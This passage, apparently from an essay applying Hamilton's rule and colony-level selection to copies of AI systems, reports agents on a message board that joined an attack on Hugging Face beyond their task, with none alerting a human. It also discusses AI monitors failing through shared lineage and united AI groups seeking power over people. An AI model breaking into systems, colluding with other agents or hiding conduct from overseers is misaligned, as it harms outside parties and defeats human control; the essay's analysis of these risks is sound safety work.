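The agents' cooperation made the attack on Hugging Face possible. METR found that they understood the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because that would be manipulative. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

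Selection among colonies would not have prevented this. It works against members that harm their own group, because such groups leave fewer successors. Harm to outsiders is different, and Hamilton's rule shows why. Suppose an act costs the actor $c$, brings its group a total benefit of $b$ and does harm $h$ to outsiders. If $r$ is the actor's relatedness to its group and $r_o$ its relatedness to the outsiders, selection favours the act when

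$$rb - r_o h > c$$

Humans carry none of the traits that AI copies inherit, so $r_o$ is zero for them and $h$ has no effect on the result. If $r$ is 1, $b$ is 3 and $c$ is 1, selection favours the act whether $h$ is 0 or 1,000.

So if the right kind of groups existed, colony-level selection would be a fairly good answer to the fear that copies will turn on one another. It would not address the fear that a united group will seek power over people, and it might make that danger greater, because a group whose members quarrel and steal from each other is easier to stop. For example, Shulman's 90 percent losses would deter an army of self-interested copies, but not one that selection had made perfectly loyal.

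Disunity among AI systems could even protect people. One way to supervise AI systems is to have some watch the others, but *The Pando Problem* warns that this may fail if the systems are less separate than they look. Shulman's inspection teams are safer in principle because their members come from rival lineages. The Hugging Face attack gives some reason for caution, since agents running on a second, different model also took part, though both models came from the same developer.

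Bringing people into the group would not necessarily help either. In Rainey's picture of businesses that reproduce, selection acts on humans and AI together, and people keep their places to the extent that they comply with the AI system's routines. He compares them to mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy. Mitochondria were once free-living bacteria, but they have lost most of their genes and come under the control of the cell nucleus. Having created AI would not by itself put people in the nucleus's controlling position.

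Selection protects outsiders only if harming them also harms the group. In the example above, selection works against the harmful act if people respond by shutting down enough copies to bring $b$ below 1. Foraging ants rarely face such a response, but people control the reproduction of most AI systems and can select for good conduct directly. People can also change the systems' conduct without selection. After the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into other systems in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the software and instructions of its public products.

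On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the model mainly responsible, along with the models derived from it, and moved the weights into restricted storage. This was selection against a whole line of models for what its copies had done to outsiders. But OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. And if the copies had held the weights themselves, nobody could have locked them away.
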